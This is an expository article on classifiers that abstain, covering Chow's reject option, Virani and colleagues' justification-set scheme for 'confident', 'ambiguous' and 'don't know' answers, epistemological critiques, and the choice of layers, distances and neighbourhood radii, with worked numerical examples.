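# Classifiers that answer "confident", "ambiguous" or "don't know" by checking their evidence

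## What a confident, an ambiguous and a don't-know answer mean

A classifier is a program that assigns each input one label from a fixed list. It might label photographs by dog breed, or use a few measurements of a tumour to label it "malignant" or "benign". An ordinary classifier always returns a label, so a dog-breed classifier that receives a photograph of a cat returns a breed of dog.

Since the 1950s engineers have designed classifiers that can withhold a label, which is called the "reject option" or "abstention". Virani, Iyer and Yang (2020) proposed a version with three answers in *Justification-Based Reliability in Machine Learning*, a paper from General Electric's research laboratory. Their scheme compares the predicted label with the labels of similar examples from the training data. The answer is confident if all the similar examples have the predicted label, ambiguous if only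 some do, and "don't know" if none do or if there are no similar examples. The paper calls these answers "I know", "I may know" and "I don't know".

### How a classifier arrives at a label

Schuster (2024) plots the tumour example on a chart in *Abstaining Machine Learning*. Each tumour is a point placed according to two measurements, the proportion of concave points and the smallest perimeter of a cell nucleus. One tumour might measure 0.17 and 152 micrometres, for example. Triangles mark tumours that doctors know to be malignant, and circles mark benign ones. The triangles and circles form two clouds that overlap in the middle.

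These labelled points are the training data. The program searches for a boundary that leaves as few of them as possible on the wrong side. A new tumour then gets the label of whichever side it falls on. Suppose one new tumour lands in the middle of the overlap and another in an empty corner of the chart, far from both clouds. Both still get a label, because each falls on one side of the boundary.

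A neural network builds its boundary in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, computes weighted sums of them and passes the sums through a simple function, often the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. An input's embedding is the list of numbers that a chosen layer computes for it. An embedding is again a position on a chart, though usually one with hundreds of axes instead of two, so we can look for training examples that lie near a new input there.

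The last layer computes one score for each label. A function called softmax then turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one. If $f_j$ is the score for label $j$, its softmax probability is

$$p_j = \frac{e^{f_j}}{\sum_k e^{f_k}}.$$

Scores of 2 for malignant and 0 for benign give a probability of 0.88 for malignant. The model predicts the label with the highest probability. An abstention scheme builds on a base classifier, which is a trained model like this one that predicts one label for every input and cannot abstain.

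An easy way for a classifier to abstain is to withhold the label whenever its highest softmax probability falls below a cutoff, say 0.9. This softmax threshold is the usual baseline for more elaborate methods. It has a known weakness even on ordinary inputs, because modern networks often produce probabilities that are too high unless someone corrects them afterwards using fresh data, as Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz (2023) point out in *Unified uncertainty calibration*.

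### Conflicting data and missing data

Neither of the two new tumours can be labelled reliably, because the one in the overlap has many neighbours with conflicting labels and the one in the corner has no neighbours. Schuster calls withholding a label "ambiguity abstention" in the first case and "outlier abstention" in the second. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) uses the terms ambiguity rejection and novelty rejection, as does *Classification with Reject Option* (2025).

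Schuster notes that detecting an ambiguous point requires labels, while detecting a point far from all the others does not. If every triangle and circle on the chart were the same grey, a reader could still see that the corner point is far from everything, but not that the other point is ambiguous.

Some outliers have no correct label on the classifier's list, like the cat, which is not any breed of dog. Others do have one, such as Schuster's example of a dog photographed in snow when all the training photographs were taken in summer. The dog's breed is on the list, but the classifier has little evidence for identifying it. Hendrickx and colleagues also include broken sensors and inputs that someone has altered to mislead the classifier.

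The wider literature describes the contrast as one between two kinds of uncertainty. Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz get them by splitting the probability density of an input $x$ with label $y$ into two factors:

$$p(x, y) = p(y \mid x)\, p(x).$$

The first factor concerns the label once the input is known, and its uncertainty is called aleatoric. This uncertainty is high when similar inputs have conflicting labels. If 70% of tumours at some spot on the chart are malignant, a thousand more tumours from that spot will confirm the 70% but won't show whether the next one is malignant. The second factor concerns how typical the input is, and its uncertainty is called epistemic. This uncertainty is high where training examples are missing, and adding examples from that region would reduce it. In their example of a classifier for cows and camels, a photograph too blurry to tell which animal it shows raises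 aleatoric uncertainty, and a photograph of a screwdriver raises epistemic uncertainty.

Aleatoric uncertainty, which authors usually call irreducible, is irreducible only for a fixed set of measurements. Two classes whose points overlap on a chart with two axes might separate when a third is added. Hendrickx and colleagues allow for this by saying that an overlap may mean features are missing. They also count it as ambiguity when someone fits a straight boundary to classes that only a curve could separate, although this case involves no randomness. A better model would help there, but more data of the same kind would not. So ambiguity and aleatoric uncertainty overlap heavily but are not the same. Whether any method can tell the two kinds of uncertainty apart in practice is an empirical question.

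Virani and colleagues define epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty in the ordinary way in their introduction, but they then describe all three answers as degrees of epistemic uncertainty, lowest for "I know" and highest for "I don't know". They seem to mean how far the training data justify the predicted label, and on that scale divided evidence does rank between unanimous evidence and none. In ordinary usage, though, an ambiguous answer is mainly a sign of aleatoric uncertainty.

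### Why a softmax threshold can pass the far point

Take a slice through the chart along the line that joins the centres of the two clouds. Suppose that the benign tumours on this line follow a bell curve centred at −1 and the malignant ones a bell curve centred at 1, both with a standard deviation of 1, and that the two are equally common. The probability that a tumour at position $v$ is malignant is then

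$$P(\text{malignant} \mid v) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2v}}.$$

This probability is exactly 0.5 at 0, midway between the clouds. A cutoff of 0.9 withholds the label between about −1.1 and 1.1, where the clouds mix, so the cutoff works as intended here.

If the far point is at 10, the formula gives a probability of malignancy above 0.99999999, which passes the threshold. Yet 10 is nine standard deviations from the centre of the malignant cloud, and practically no malignant tumour lies there either. The height of the malignant curve at that point is about $10^{-18}$, and the benign curve is about 485 million times lower. The probability depends only on the ratio of the two heights, however small both are, because the probabilities of the listed labels must add up to one and there is no share for "neither".

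That calculation assumes perfect knowledge of the two curves, whereas real networks have to learn from examples. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that networks with ReLU layers are no more cautious. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into finitely many regions, and inside each region every score is a linear function of the input plus a constant. A point that moves outward from the origin in a straight line eventually enters a region that it never leaves, and from then on each label's score changes at a constant rate. For almost any direction, the gap between the highest score and the others therefore grows without limit, and softmax converts that gap into a probability that approaches 1. The proof requires that no two labels have identical weights within a region, a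 condition that a normally trained network would hardly ever break. Hein and colleagues conclude that techniques that look only at the classifier's output, including the reject option, cannot identify these inputs.

Hein and colleagues say that the theorem does not apply directly to images, though they cite earlier reports of confident predictions on images unrelated to the task. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so no image lies arbitrarily far from the training data. Some designs also avoid the problem. In a radial basis function network, scores fade with distance from the training examples, so the probabilities far away become nearly equal. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that adding an output class of a particular form fixes the problem in ReLU networks, because the extra class dominates the original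 ones far from the data. Both remedies take distance from the training data into account. A plain softmax threshold does not, so it may flag the tumour in the overlap between classes but accept the one in the corner, far from the training data.

### The reject option from 1957 to 2012

The softmax threshold descends from a rule for reading bank cheques. C. K. Chow, an engineer at the Burroughs Corporation, wanted machines to recognise numerals in magnetic ink despite worn print and electrical noise. His 1957 paper, *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions* (reprinted in Agrawala, *Machine Recognition of Patterns*, 1977), describes a system that identifies a character or rejects it "if the data are ambiguous". Rejected characters could be rescanned or sent to a person.

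Chow's second paper, from 1970 and also in Agrawala's collection, states the rule in the form that people still use. The rule accepts an input only if its most probable label has a probability of at least $1 - t$, where $t$ is a number between 0 and 1. If the penalty is 0 for a correct reading and 1 for an error, the best $t$ equals the penalty for a rejection. For example, if a rejection is a tenth as bad as an error, the label needs a probability of at least 0.9. Chow proved that no other rule with the same error rate rejects fewer inputs. For two bell curves, he found that the best rule rejects only the inputs in a band around the midpoint.

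The optimal rule accepts a point at 10 because Chow assumed that the list of classes is complete and that their probabilities are known. If malignant and benign tumours are the only possibilities, and the bell curves are correct that far out, then a tumour at 10 is almost certainly malignant. The rule fails when something else can turn up, or when the curves are only guesses beyond the range of the data.

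According to *A family of measures for best top-n class-selective decision rules* (Le Capitaine and Frélicot, 2012), Dubuisson and Masson dealt with that possibility in 1993 by adding a separate test on the density of the input under all the classes together. If that density is below a cutoff, the input is too far from every class and the system rejects it for distance. This test catches the point at 10, where both curves are close to zero, and Chow's test still catches the point at 0.

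Thien M. Ha contributed the other half of the three-answer idea. Chow's rule treats an ambiguous character as if it could be anything, even when only two readings are plausible. Ha (1997), in *The optimum class-selective rejection rule*, proposed returning the plausible labels instead. Ha's rule keeps the most probable label and any other whose probability exceeds a cutoff. A smudged numeral with probabilities of 0.48 for "3", 0.47 for "8" and 0.05 for "5" yields the set {3, 8} at a cutoff of 0.2. Ha (1997), in *Comparison of class-selective rejection rules for OCR* (optical character recognition), counts such an answer as correct if the true label is in the set and as an error otherwise. Larger sets make errors rarer but leave more work for whoever must choose among the labels. *Classification with Reject Option* places this partial rejection close to conformal prediction, a method of building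 label sets with a guaranteed error rate.

Ha's rule never returns an empty set, so it can't leave the point in the corner unlabelled. Le Capitaine and Frélicot combined the two lines of work in a rule that can select no label, one label or several. They recommend scores that depend on the distance to each class and need not add up to one, so they can all be low at once.

The distinction between a conflict of labels and a lack of data was 27 years old when Virani and colleagues took it up. Their contribution was to take the evidence from the training examples instead of estimating a density or trusting the output probabilities. They look up the training examples near an input, both at the network's input and in its hidden layers, and check the prediction against those examples' labels. They can do this for a network that somebody else has already trained.

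### Coverage, confident accuracy and confident error rate

Suppose a classifier examines 1,000 tumours. It gives a confident answer for 700, an ambiguous one for 200 and "don't know" for 100. Of the 700 confident answers, 686 are right.

Coverage is the share of inputs that get a confident answer, here 700 out of 1,000, or 70%. Confident accuracy is the share of confident answers that are right, here 686 out of 700, or 98%. The confident error rate is the share of all inputs that get a confident but wrong answer, here 14 out of 1,000, or 1.4%. It equals coverage times one minus confident accuracy, $0.70 \times 0.02$. It is the same as Chow's error rate, which is the number of mistakes on accepted inputs divided by the number of all inputs.

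A stricter setting might give confident answers for only 300 tumours and get 297 of them right. Confident accuracy rises from 98% to 99%, confident errors drop from 14 to 3, and another 400 tumours go to a pathologist. Whether the stricter setting is better depends on the pathologist's time and the harm of a wrong diagnosis. Confident accuracy alone doesn't show how many errors were avoided or how many more tumours were referred. Hendrickx and colleagues describe the same trade-off, in which a system can raise its accuracy by answering only the easiest cases but becomes useless at the extreme.

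All three figures also depend on which inputs are in the test set. Suppose 100 readings from a faulty scanner are added to the original 1,000 tumours. These readings are out-of-distribution, meaning they come from a different source than the training data, and no label is right for them. If 40 of them get a confident answer, the confident errors rise from 14 to 54 and the confident error rate rises from 1.4% to 4.9%, while coverage falls only from 70% to 67%. A test set without such readings would not have revealed these errors, which is why Hendrickx and colleagues want test data to include examples of every kind of input the system is supposed to reject.

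## Building the justification set and assigning the answer

Virani and colleagues' scheme needs a trained base classifier, the examples it was trained on, and a choice of one or more of its layers. A preparation stage runs once and stores the training examples in a searchable form. An answering stage then runs for every new input.

### From stored examples to an answer

During preparation, the program runs every training example through the network and records the embedding from each chosen layer, together with the example's label. It then builds a ball tree for each layer, an index that groups nearby points into balls and those balls into larger ones. A search can skip any ball that is too far from the new input, so the average search time grows only with the logarithm of the number of examples. Memory use grows in proportion to that number, because the program keeps every example. The developer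 then uses labelled examples held out from training to choose how far from an input to search.

When a new input arrives, the program does the following:

1. It runs the base classifier to get a predicted label.
2. It records the input's embedding in each chosen layer.
3. In each of those layers, it searches for training examples whose embeddings lie near the new one.
4. It collects the labels of these neighbours, which form the layer's support.
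5. It combines the supports into the justification set.
6. It compares the justification set with the predicted label and assigns one of the three answers.

For the formulas, let $X$ be the set of training examples, $f(z)$ the recorded label of example $z$, and $h_i(z)$ its embedding in layer $i$. The neighbourhood $N_i(x)$ contains the training examples whose embeddings in layer $i$ count as near that of the new input $x$. With a fixed radius, for example, it contains every $z$ in $X$ for which $h_i(z)$ lies within that radius of $h_i(x)$. The support of $x$ in layer $i$ is the set of labels found in this neighbourhood:

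$$S_i(x) = \{\, f(z) : z \in N_i(x) \,\}.$$

A support records which labels occur among the neighbours but not how often. If 49 neighbours are benign and one is malignant, the support is {benign, malignant}, the same as for an even split.

If $I$ is the set of chosen layers, the justification set is

$$J(x) = \begin{cases} \varnothing & \text{if } S_i(x) = \varnothing \text{ for any } i \in I, \\ \bigcup_{i \in I} S_i(x) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

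With $g(x)$ for the predicted label, the answer is

$$\begin{cases} \text{confident} & \text{if } J(x) = \{g(x)\}, \\ \text{ambiguous} & \text{if } g(x) \in J(x) \text{ and } J(x) \text{ has other members,} \\ \text{don't know} & \text{if } g(x) \notin J(x). \end{cases}$$

The program returns the base classifier's predicted label along with the answer, even when the answer is "don't know". The answer indicates how far the training data support the label but never corrects the classifier. Whoever uses the output decides whether to act on it.

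An ambiguous answer can contain the right label even when the prediction is wrong. Iyer, Virani and colleagues give two examples with handwritten digits in *Mixed Initiative Approach for Reliable Tagging of Maintenance Records with Machine Learning*. For an image of a 4, the classifier predicts 4 and the justification set is {4, 9}. For an image of a 7, the classifier predicts 1, but the justification set is {1, 7}, so a person who checks both candidates can find the correct digit.

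### An example with nine training points

Suppose that each input is a single number and the only layer in use is the input itself. Class 0 has training examples at 1.0, 1.5, 2.0, 3.1 and 7.0, and class 1 has examples at 3.4, 4.0, 4.5 and 5.0. The base classifier predicts class 1 for anything above 3.2 and class 0 otherwise. An input's neighbours are the training examples within 0.5 of it.

| Input | Neighbours | Justification set | Predicted label | Answer |
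|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 1.0 and 1.5 (class 0) | {0} | 0 | confident |
| 3.3 | 3.1 (class 0) and 3.4 (class 1) | {0, 1} | 1 | ambiguous |
| 9 | none | empty | 1 | don't know |
| 7.2 | 7.0 (class 0) | {0} | 1 | don't know |

The same calculation works for every point on the line. Answers are ambiguous from 2.9 to 3.6, around the classifier's boundary, where examples of both classes are within the radius. They are "don't know" below 0.5, above 5.5, and between 2.5 and 2.6, and confident everywhere else. The gap between 2.5 and 2.6 exists because the examples at 2.0 and 3.1 are both slightly too far away. An input of 2.55 is not unusual, since it has class 0 examples on both sides, and a radius of 0.55 would close the gap.

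### Two situations under one name

The inputs 9 and 7.2 both get "don't know", 9 because there is no evidence there and 7.2 because the evidence contradicts the prediction. Virani and colleagues call the part of the input space that gets "don't know" the "region of extrapolation". That name describes 9 well but not 7.2, which is only 0.2 away from an example.

The two inputs also call for different responses. Someone investigating the 9 would ask whether the sensor is broken or whether the input belongs to this task at all. For the 7.2, somebody may have mislabelled the example at 7.0, in which case the classifier is right, or class 0 may have a second cluster around 7, which a classifier with a single cutoff at 3.2 cannot represent. More labelled examples from around 7 would show which explanation is correct. Iyer and colleagues, who apply the scheme to aircraft maintenance records, say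 that it can also identify old records whose tags are probably wrong.

A program can easily separate the two situations by checking whether the justification set is empty, but the published rule treats them the same. It also gives "don't know" when the neighbours disagree and none has the predicted label. For example, if the classifier predicts "fox" and the neighbours are dogs and wolves, the answer is "don't know" rather than "ambiguous", although the evidence is as divided as it was at 3.3.

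The meaning of each answer depends on how the program defines a neighbourhood. Some versions take a fixed number of nearest examples, however far away they are, so no support is ever empty and every "don't know" comes from contrary evidence. In the example above, the three nearest neighbours of 9 are at 7.0, 5.0 and 4.5. Their labels give {0, 1}, so the far-off input is classified as "ambiguous".

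*Variational Encoder-Based Reliable Classification* (Bhushan, Yang and colleagues, 2020), from the same laboratory, describes a variant that extends the ambiguous answer to some images that may have been tampered with. Its network learns both to classify an image and to rebuild it from a list of 16 numbers. If the rebuilt image differs too much from the original, which may indicate tampering, the program adds an arbitrary extra element to the justification set. A set that contained only "3" then has two members, so a confident answer becomes ambiguous even though every neighbour is a 3.

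### Union, intersection and the empty layer

With several layers, the program has to combine their supports. Virani and colleagues take the union, which they call "liberal" because a label enters the justification set if it appears in even one support. However, the union is stricter about confident answers than an intersection, which keeps only the labels that all the supports share. With the union, the program gives a confident answer only if every layer's support contains the predicted label and nothing else. This table compares the two methods for an input with predicted label 1 and two chosen layers.

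| Support in early layer | Support in late layer | Answer with union | Answer with intersection |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1} | {1} | confident | confident |
| {0, 1} | {1} | ambiguous | confident |
| {0} | {1} | ambiguous | don't know |
| {0, 1} | {1, 2} | ambiguous | confident |

In the last row, the evidence is divided in both layers, but the intersection produces a confident answer because the layers have only one label in common. A union can't hide a conflict this way because it keeps every label from both layers.

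Checking more than one layer matters most when someone has altered an input on purpose. To make the network classify a slightly altered image of a 3 as an 8, an attacker has to push the image's embedding in the last layers towards those of real 8s. A check of the last layer alone may then find only 8s nearby and give a confident answer. In an earlier layer, the image may still lie among the 3s. If so, the union of the labels from the two layers is {3, 8}, and the answer is ambiguous. Virani and colleagues reason that if the neighbours in layers near the input and near the output all have the same label, any alteration has failed to change the network's label for the input.

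The justification set is the union of the layers' supports, except that a single empty support makes the whole set empty. Without this exception, an empty support would have no effect on the union. Suppose we remove the stray point at 7.0 from the nine-point example and add a hidden layer that caps every value at 5. A ReLU can do this by computing $5 - \text{ReLU}(5 - v)$ for an input $v$. The input 9 has no neighbours at the input layer, but in the hidden layer it becomes 5, and its neighbours are the examples at 4.5 and 5.0, both of class 1. The plain union of the empty set and {1} is {1}, which would make the answer confident. But the hidden layer has lost the information that made 9 unusual, so its support can't make up for the missing one.

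With this exception, each additional layer is another place where the search may find nothing and leave the set empty, even for an ordinary input. Adding a layer can never turn an "ambiguous" or "don't know" answer into a "confident" one, so it either lowers coverage or leaves it unchanged. The exception also discards the neighbours found in other layers, so an input with ten agreeing neighbours in one layer and none in another gets the same empty set as an input with no neighbours anywhere.

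### Knowledge without the truth condition

The word "justification" comes from epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge. Virani and colleagues started from an analysis set out in *The Analysis of Knowledge*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Under this analysis, a person knows something if and only if it is true, they believe it, and they are justified in believing it. The third condition rules out lucky guesses. Someone who feels certain for no reason that a coin will land tails does not know that it will, even if it does. Virani and colleagues credit this analysis to Plato, whose *Theaetetus* argues that true opinion is not enough for knowledge. According to the encyclopedia, however, the three-part analysis dates from the twentieth century, when its critics first spelled it out.

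For a classifier, the predicted label serves as the belief. If it labels a camera image "human", the belief is that the image shows a human. People usually rely on such a label because the model has high average accuracy. Virani and colleagues object that this justification is the same for every image, including those the model gets wrong. They want a justification specific to each image, and they take it from the labels of nearby training examples.

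They drop the truth condition because nobody can check it when the program makes a prediction, and if the true label were available, nobody would need the classifier. They add that most scientific knowledge is in the same position, because it consists of claims supported by experiments or proofs.

In this scheme, "I know" means only that the evidence permits a single label and that the classifier predicted that label, so an "I know" can be false. This differs from ordinary usage, because most philosophers hold that nobody can know a falsehood. For example, people who felt sure that Hillary Clinton would win the 2016 election did not know it. Developers later measure how often the "I know" answers are correct by computing confident accuracy on test data with known labels.

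The scheme also does not ensure that a belief supported by evidence is held because of that evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Ingrid, who ignores excellent evidence that a neighbourhood is dangerous but comes to believe it when a black cat crosses the street. The base classifier resembles Ingrid because it computes a label from its weights without reference to the stored examples. A unanimous justification set therefore shows that the label fits the evidence, but not that the network reached the label in a sound way. Using embeddings from late layers reduces this problem, since the rest of the network treats inputs with similar embeddings almost alike, but does not eliminate it. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) describes AI systems that act correctly while giving incorrect explanations, and classes such successes as luck.

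### When the neighbours agree and still mislead

Even a justified true belief can be right by luck. Edmund Gettier made this objection famous in 1963, and philosophers now call such examples Gettier cases. In one from the encyclopedia, James sees a lifelike robot dog in a field and takes it for a real one. A real dog is hidden a few feet away. James's belief that there is a dog in the field is justified and true, yet most philosophers would deny that he knows it.

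Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, asks whether the outputs of accurate models are like this. In the main example, a hospital trains a model to detect Covid-19 in chest x-rays. The negative images come from one public collection and the positive images from another. They differ in how much space appears above the patients' shoulders, and the model uses this difference as a shortcut. It performs very well on test images from the same collections.

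A justification set would probably not expose the shortcut. If the model's late layers respond to the framing, an x-ray framed like those in the positive collection will have positive neighbours. The classifier will then confidently answer "Covid" whether or not the patient has it, so its correct answers are partly luck. The neighbours are not an independent check, because the network that learned the shortcut also computes the embeddings, and the labels come from the same two collections.

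Durán makes a general form of this complaint in *Machine learning, justification, and computational reliabilism*, arguing that it is circular to justify an output by pointing to the functions that produced it. Durán's example is a network that the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 to label identity photographs as "criminal" or "non-criminal". They reported high accuracy, but Durán denies that this justifies believing somebody is a criminal on the basis of facial traits. A justification set would not help, because if the network places a new face among the faces of convicted people, the set contains only "criminal" and the answer is "confident".

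The scheme partly avoids circularity because people labeled the training examples. But in all six of the main experiments by Virani and colleagues, the supports come from hidden or final layers and never from the raw input, so the network's own functions determine the distances and therefore which examples count as similar.

In a test Vandenburgh describes, a detector did worse on composite images that combined healthy lungs with background features from Covid patients. A developer who suspects such a shortcut could add these composites to the stored examples with the label "healthy", without retraining the network. If the model relies on the background, the composites will land among the positive examples, the supports will contain both labels, and the answers there will become ambiguous. Iyer and colleagues recommend showing users the neighbours, which may also help them notice a shortcut.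 A radiologist who sees that the neighbours share a framing but not a lung pattern has reason to distrust a confident answer.

Reliabilists would raise a different objection. They hold, following Alvin Goldman (1979), that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. Smart, James and colleagues (2020), in *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough*, argue that people who use machine learning implicitly hold this view. An expert bird-watcher can recognise a flycatcher without being able to explain how, and people likewise accept a good bird classifier's output without an explanation. If reliabilists are right, the neighbours add nothing to the justification unless confident answers are usually correct, so the main evidence that a confident answer is justified is the measured accuracy of such answers.

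A model can be reliable on average and still be useless. Vandenburgh gives the example of a disease that affects 2% of patients. A model that almost never detects it will be right about 98% of the time. The justification set can reveal this failure for an individual patient. When the model predicts "healthy" for an ill patient, the answer is "don't know" if the patient's neighbours are also ill, and "ambiguous" if some are ill and some are healthy. The patient gets a confident wrong answer only if all the neighbours are healthy.

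Reliabilists also have to say which process they mean, a difficulty Conee and Feldman raise in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*. The same diagnosis is an output of the model, of the model for elderly patients, and of the model for blurred x-rays, and accuracy may differ between these groups. Kearney and Pilarski (2019), in *When is a Prediction Knowledge?*, also conclude that nothing in the world singles out one set of situations as the right one for judging a prediction. They show, too, that accuracy can favour the wrong predictor. Of two programs that predicted the elbow angle of a robotic arm, the one that merely tracked the current angle had a smaller error than the one whose predictions rose and fell ahead of the movement.

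The three answers provide a more useful group than "all outputs of the model", though they do not solve the problem of choosing a group. Confident accuracy covers only inputs whose neighbours all agree with the prediction, so for such an input it is more informative to a user than overall accuracy.

A search for neighbours also catches one kind of justified mistake that a reliable rule makes. Smart and colleagues mention dragonflies, which find water by its polarised light and get stuck in pools of oil because oil polarises light far more strongly. A rule that accepts anything above a certain polarisation accepts oil, just as the base classifier in the example predicts class 1 for an input of 9. A search within a fixed radius would find no earlier pool with such strong polarisation, so the classifier would answer "don't know".

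Many philosophers try to exclude luck with a safety condition, which requires that a belief could not easily have been wrong. A unanimous neighbourhood seems to test for this, since it shows that similar inputs had the same label, but Vandenburgh warns that similar situations can produce distant data points and different situations can produce close ones. If a patient stands a few centimetres to one side, the situation hardly changes but many pixels do. This kind of mismatch leads to needless abstention. Bhushan and colleagues say that straight-line distance in early layers can produce an "ill-informed justification" and frequent ambiguous and don't-know answers. The opposite mismatch leads to confident errors. For example, if a hacker replaces a healthy patient's x-ray with a copy of one from a Covid patient, the distance between the images is zero although the situations are very different.

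Safety also depends on where someone uses the classifier. Vandenburgh imagines a detector that separates Covid patients from healthy ones but mistakes SARS for Covid. Its diagnoses are safe in a hospital with almost no SARS patients, but where there are many, even a correct diagnosis of Covid is unsafe because the patient could easily have had SARS. Goldman described the same problem in 1976 with a driver who looks at a real barn in a county full of painted barn fronts.

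The justification set is the same in both hospitals because it depends only on the x-ray, the network and the stored examples. If the stored examples include no SARS patients and the network places SARS x-rays among the Covid ones, the classifier gives those patients a confident but wrong answer. The hospital can discover this only by checking the classifier on its own patients, and it could then add labelled SARS x-rays from that check to the stored examples.

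## Choosing the layers, the distance and the neighbourhood size

The builder must choose which layers to search, how to measure distance between embeddings, and how near a training example must be to count as a neighbour. These choices don't change the base classifier, so the builder can try many settings without retraining it.

### Which layers to search

The last layer usually takes the least compute to search, because its embedding contains only one number per label, the score that softmax turns into a probability. However, these scores also determine the predicted label, so neighbours in this layer that share that label are weak evidence for it.

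Neighbours in the raw input don't depend on the network. But even a colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers, which makes the search slow, and two images of the same thing can be far apart when compared pixel by pixel.

Virani and colleagues recommend combining a layer near the input, if it is small enough to search, with a layer near the output, but in their experiments both layers came late in the network. For MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, they used the second of two hidden layers, which outputs 32 numbers, and the ten final scores. Their supplement compares such pairs with the last layer alone on MNIST, on German traffic signs in eight groups, and on Synthetic Control, a set of artificial time series. The table shows the results for a fixed radius, with confident error rates calculated from the published coverage and confident accuracy. "Noise" means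 random changes to the numbers in the input, and "attack" means changes calculated to make the classifier fail.

| Data | Layers | Coverage, clean inputs | Confident error rate, clean | Confident error rate, noise | Confident error rate, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic Control | two | 90% | 0.0% | 0.6% | 2.0% |
| Synthetic Control | last only | 92% | 0.4% | 3.0% | 16.0% |
| MNIST | two | 59% | 0.2% | 1.1% | 0.0% |
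| MNIST | last only | 79% | 1.1% | 9.5% | 0.0% |
| Traffic signs | two | 49% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 13.8% |
| Traffic signs | last only | 74% | 0.4% | 1.9% | 18.1% |

Coverage was higher with the last layer alone than with two layers, but confident errors on noisy inputs were about five to ten times as common. The difference in coverage explains only part of this increase. On noisy digits, 90% of the confident answers were right with two layers and 74% with one. Under attack, using a second layer helped a great deal on the time series and a little on the traffic signs. It made no difference on the digits, where the classifier already gave almost no confident answers on attacked images with a fixed radius in the last layer.

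Virani and colleagues tune the radii automatically for coverage but choose the layers by hand. Tuning the layers for coverage would not work, because adding a layer never raises coverage, so a search for maximum coverage would always end with a single layer.

More recent work supports using layers before the last one. *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) tested every layer of an image network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Some hidden layers were consistently better than the final scores at spotting unfamiliar images. Early layers, which respond to edges and simple patterns, seemed to suit cases where the subject is familiar but the image quality has changed. However, the experiment used the unfamiliar test images to find the best layer, and someone building a classifier would not have those images.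 Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2025), in *Mysteries of the Deep*, avoid this problem with a criterion that picks complementary layers without any unfamiliar data. They report improvements of up to 10% on far out-of-distribution images and over 7% on near ones.

Gul, Elmahallawy and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype Fusion*, also find that intermediate layers are about as informative as the second-to-last one, which most detectors use. Combining layers improved AUROC by up to 4.41%. (AUROC is the probability that a detector rates a random unfamiliar input as more suspicious than a random familiar one.) *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization* (2025) instead measured how accurately a small classifier that reads a given layer can label inputs from a changed source. Across six datasets, the best intermediate layer generally beat the last.

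These results show that earlier layers contain useful information, but not that a justification set uses it well. A detector that merges layers into one score can let strong evidence in one layer outweigh weak evidence in another, but a justification set can't, because a single stray label in any layer prevents a confident answer.

### Distance and similarity of meaning

Virani and colleagues measure closeness by Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared differences between two lists of numbers. They describe the mismatch between this distance and similarity of meaning as their most crucial difficulty.

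For example, each MNIST image has 784 pixels with values from 0 to 1. Brightening every pixel by 0.1 moves the image a distance of $0.1 \times \sqrt{784} = 2.8$, but the digit still looks the same. Turning eight black pixels white moves the image about as far, $\sqrt{8} \approx 2.8$, and a stroke of eight pixels can be enough to make a 1 look like a 7. A radius that accepts the brightened image therefore also accepts the one with the added stroke.

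Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers*, met the same problem in classifiers that label an image by its nearest stored prototype. Such classifiers are not competitive on CIFAR-10 when they use pixel distances. Voráček and Hein switched to LPIPS, a distance that other researchers designed to match human judgement. LPIPS runs both images through a fixed network, rescales the outputs of several layers, and adds up the differences with weights learned from people's similarity ratings. This amounts to measuring distance between embeddings instead of pixels.

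Distances in late layers also reflect meaning better, because training pushes examples of the same class together. But a late layer may discard whatever made an input unusual. Bhushan and colleagues instead search only their specially trained 16-number embedding.

A builder can also divide each embedding by its length before comparing it with others. Two embeddings then differ only in direction, and the distance between them is always between 0 and 2, whatever the layer. *COMBOOD* (Rajasekaran, Sajol and colleagues, 2026) does this for the second-to-last layer but notes that this discards the length, which can itself be a sign of an unfamiliar input. It adds a second measurement, the Mahalanobis distance, which scales each difference by how much the training examples vary in that direction, and applies it to the largest and smallest values in each layer. For a network trained on CIFAR-10,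 the addition raised AUROC on far out-of-distribution images from 93.0% to 94.6%. For one trained on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, it lowered AUROC on near out-of-distribution images from 80.2% to 78.8%.

### Carrying a radius from one layer to the next

A radius of 0.5 may be large in one layer and tiny in the next. Virani and colleagues derive a bound that converts one into the other. Suppose the next layer multiplies an embedding by a matrix of weights $W$, adds a constant and applies a function such as the ReLU. For any two inputs $x$ and $z$,

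$$\lVert h_{i+1}(x) - h_{i+1}(z) \rVert \;\le\; L\sqrt{\lambda}\;\lVert h_i(x) - h_i(z) \rVert .$$

The constant cancels when we subtract one embedding from the other. $W$ can stretch any difference by at most a factor of $\sqrt{\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ is the largest eigenvalue of $WW^T$. The function can stretch it by at most a factor of $L$, which is 1 for the ReLU. If the radius in layer $i$ is $\varepsilon_i$, then a radius of $L\sqrt{\lambda}\,\varepsilon_i$ in the next layer keeps every neighbour that the input had in layer $i$.

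However, $\sqrt{\lambda}$ describes only the direction of greatest stretch. If a layer triples the first number of an embedding and halves the second, the bound turns a radius of 0.5 into 1.5. But two embeddings that differ only in the second number, by 0.5, end up 0.25 apart, so the new radius is six times too large for them. After five such layers the radius grows to 121.5, and the neighbourhood may include examples that were never close to the input.

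The bound also affects the justification set. If every early neighbour remains a neighbour later, the late support contains every label in the early support, so their union is the late support. The early layer can then change the answer only if its support is empty.

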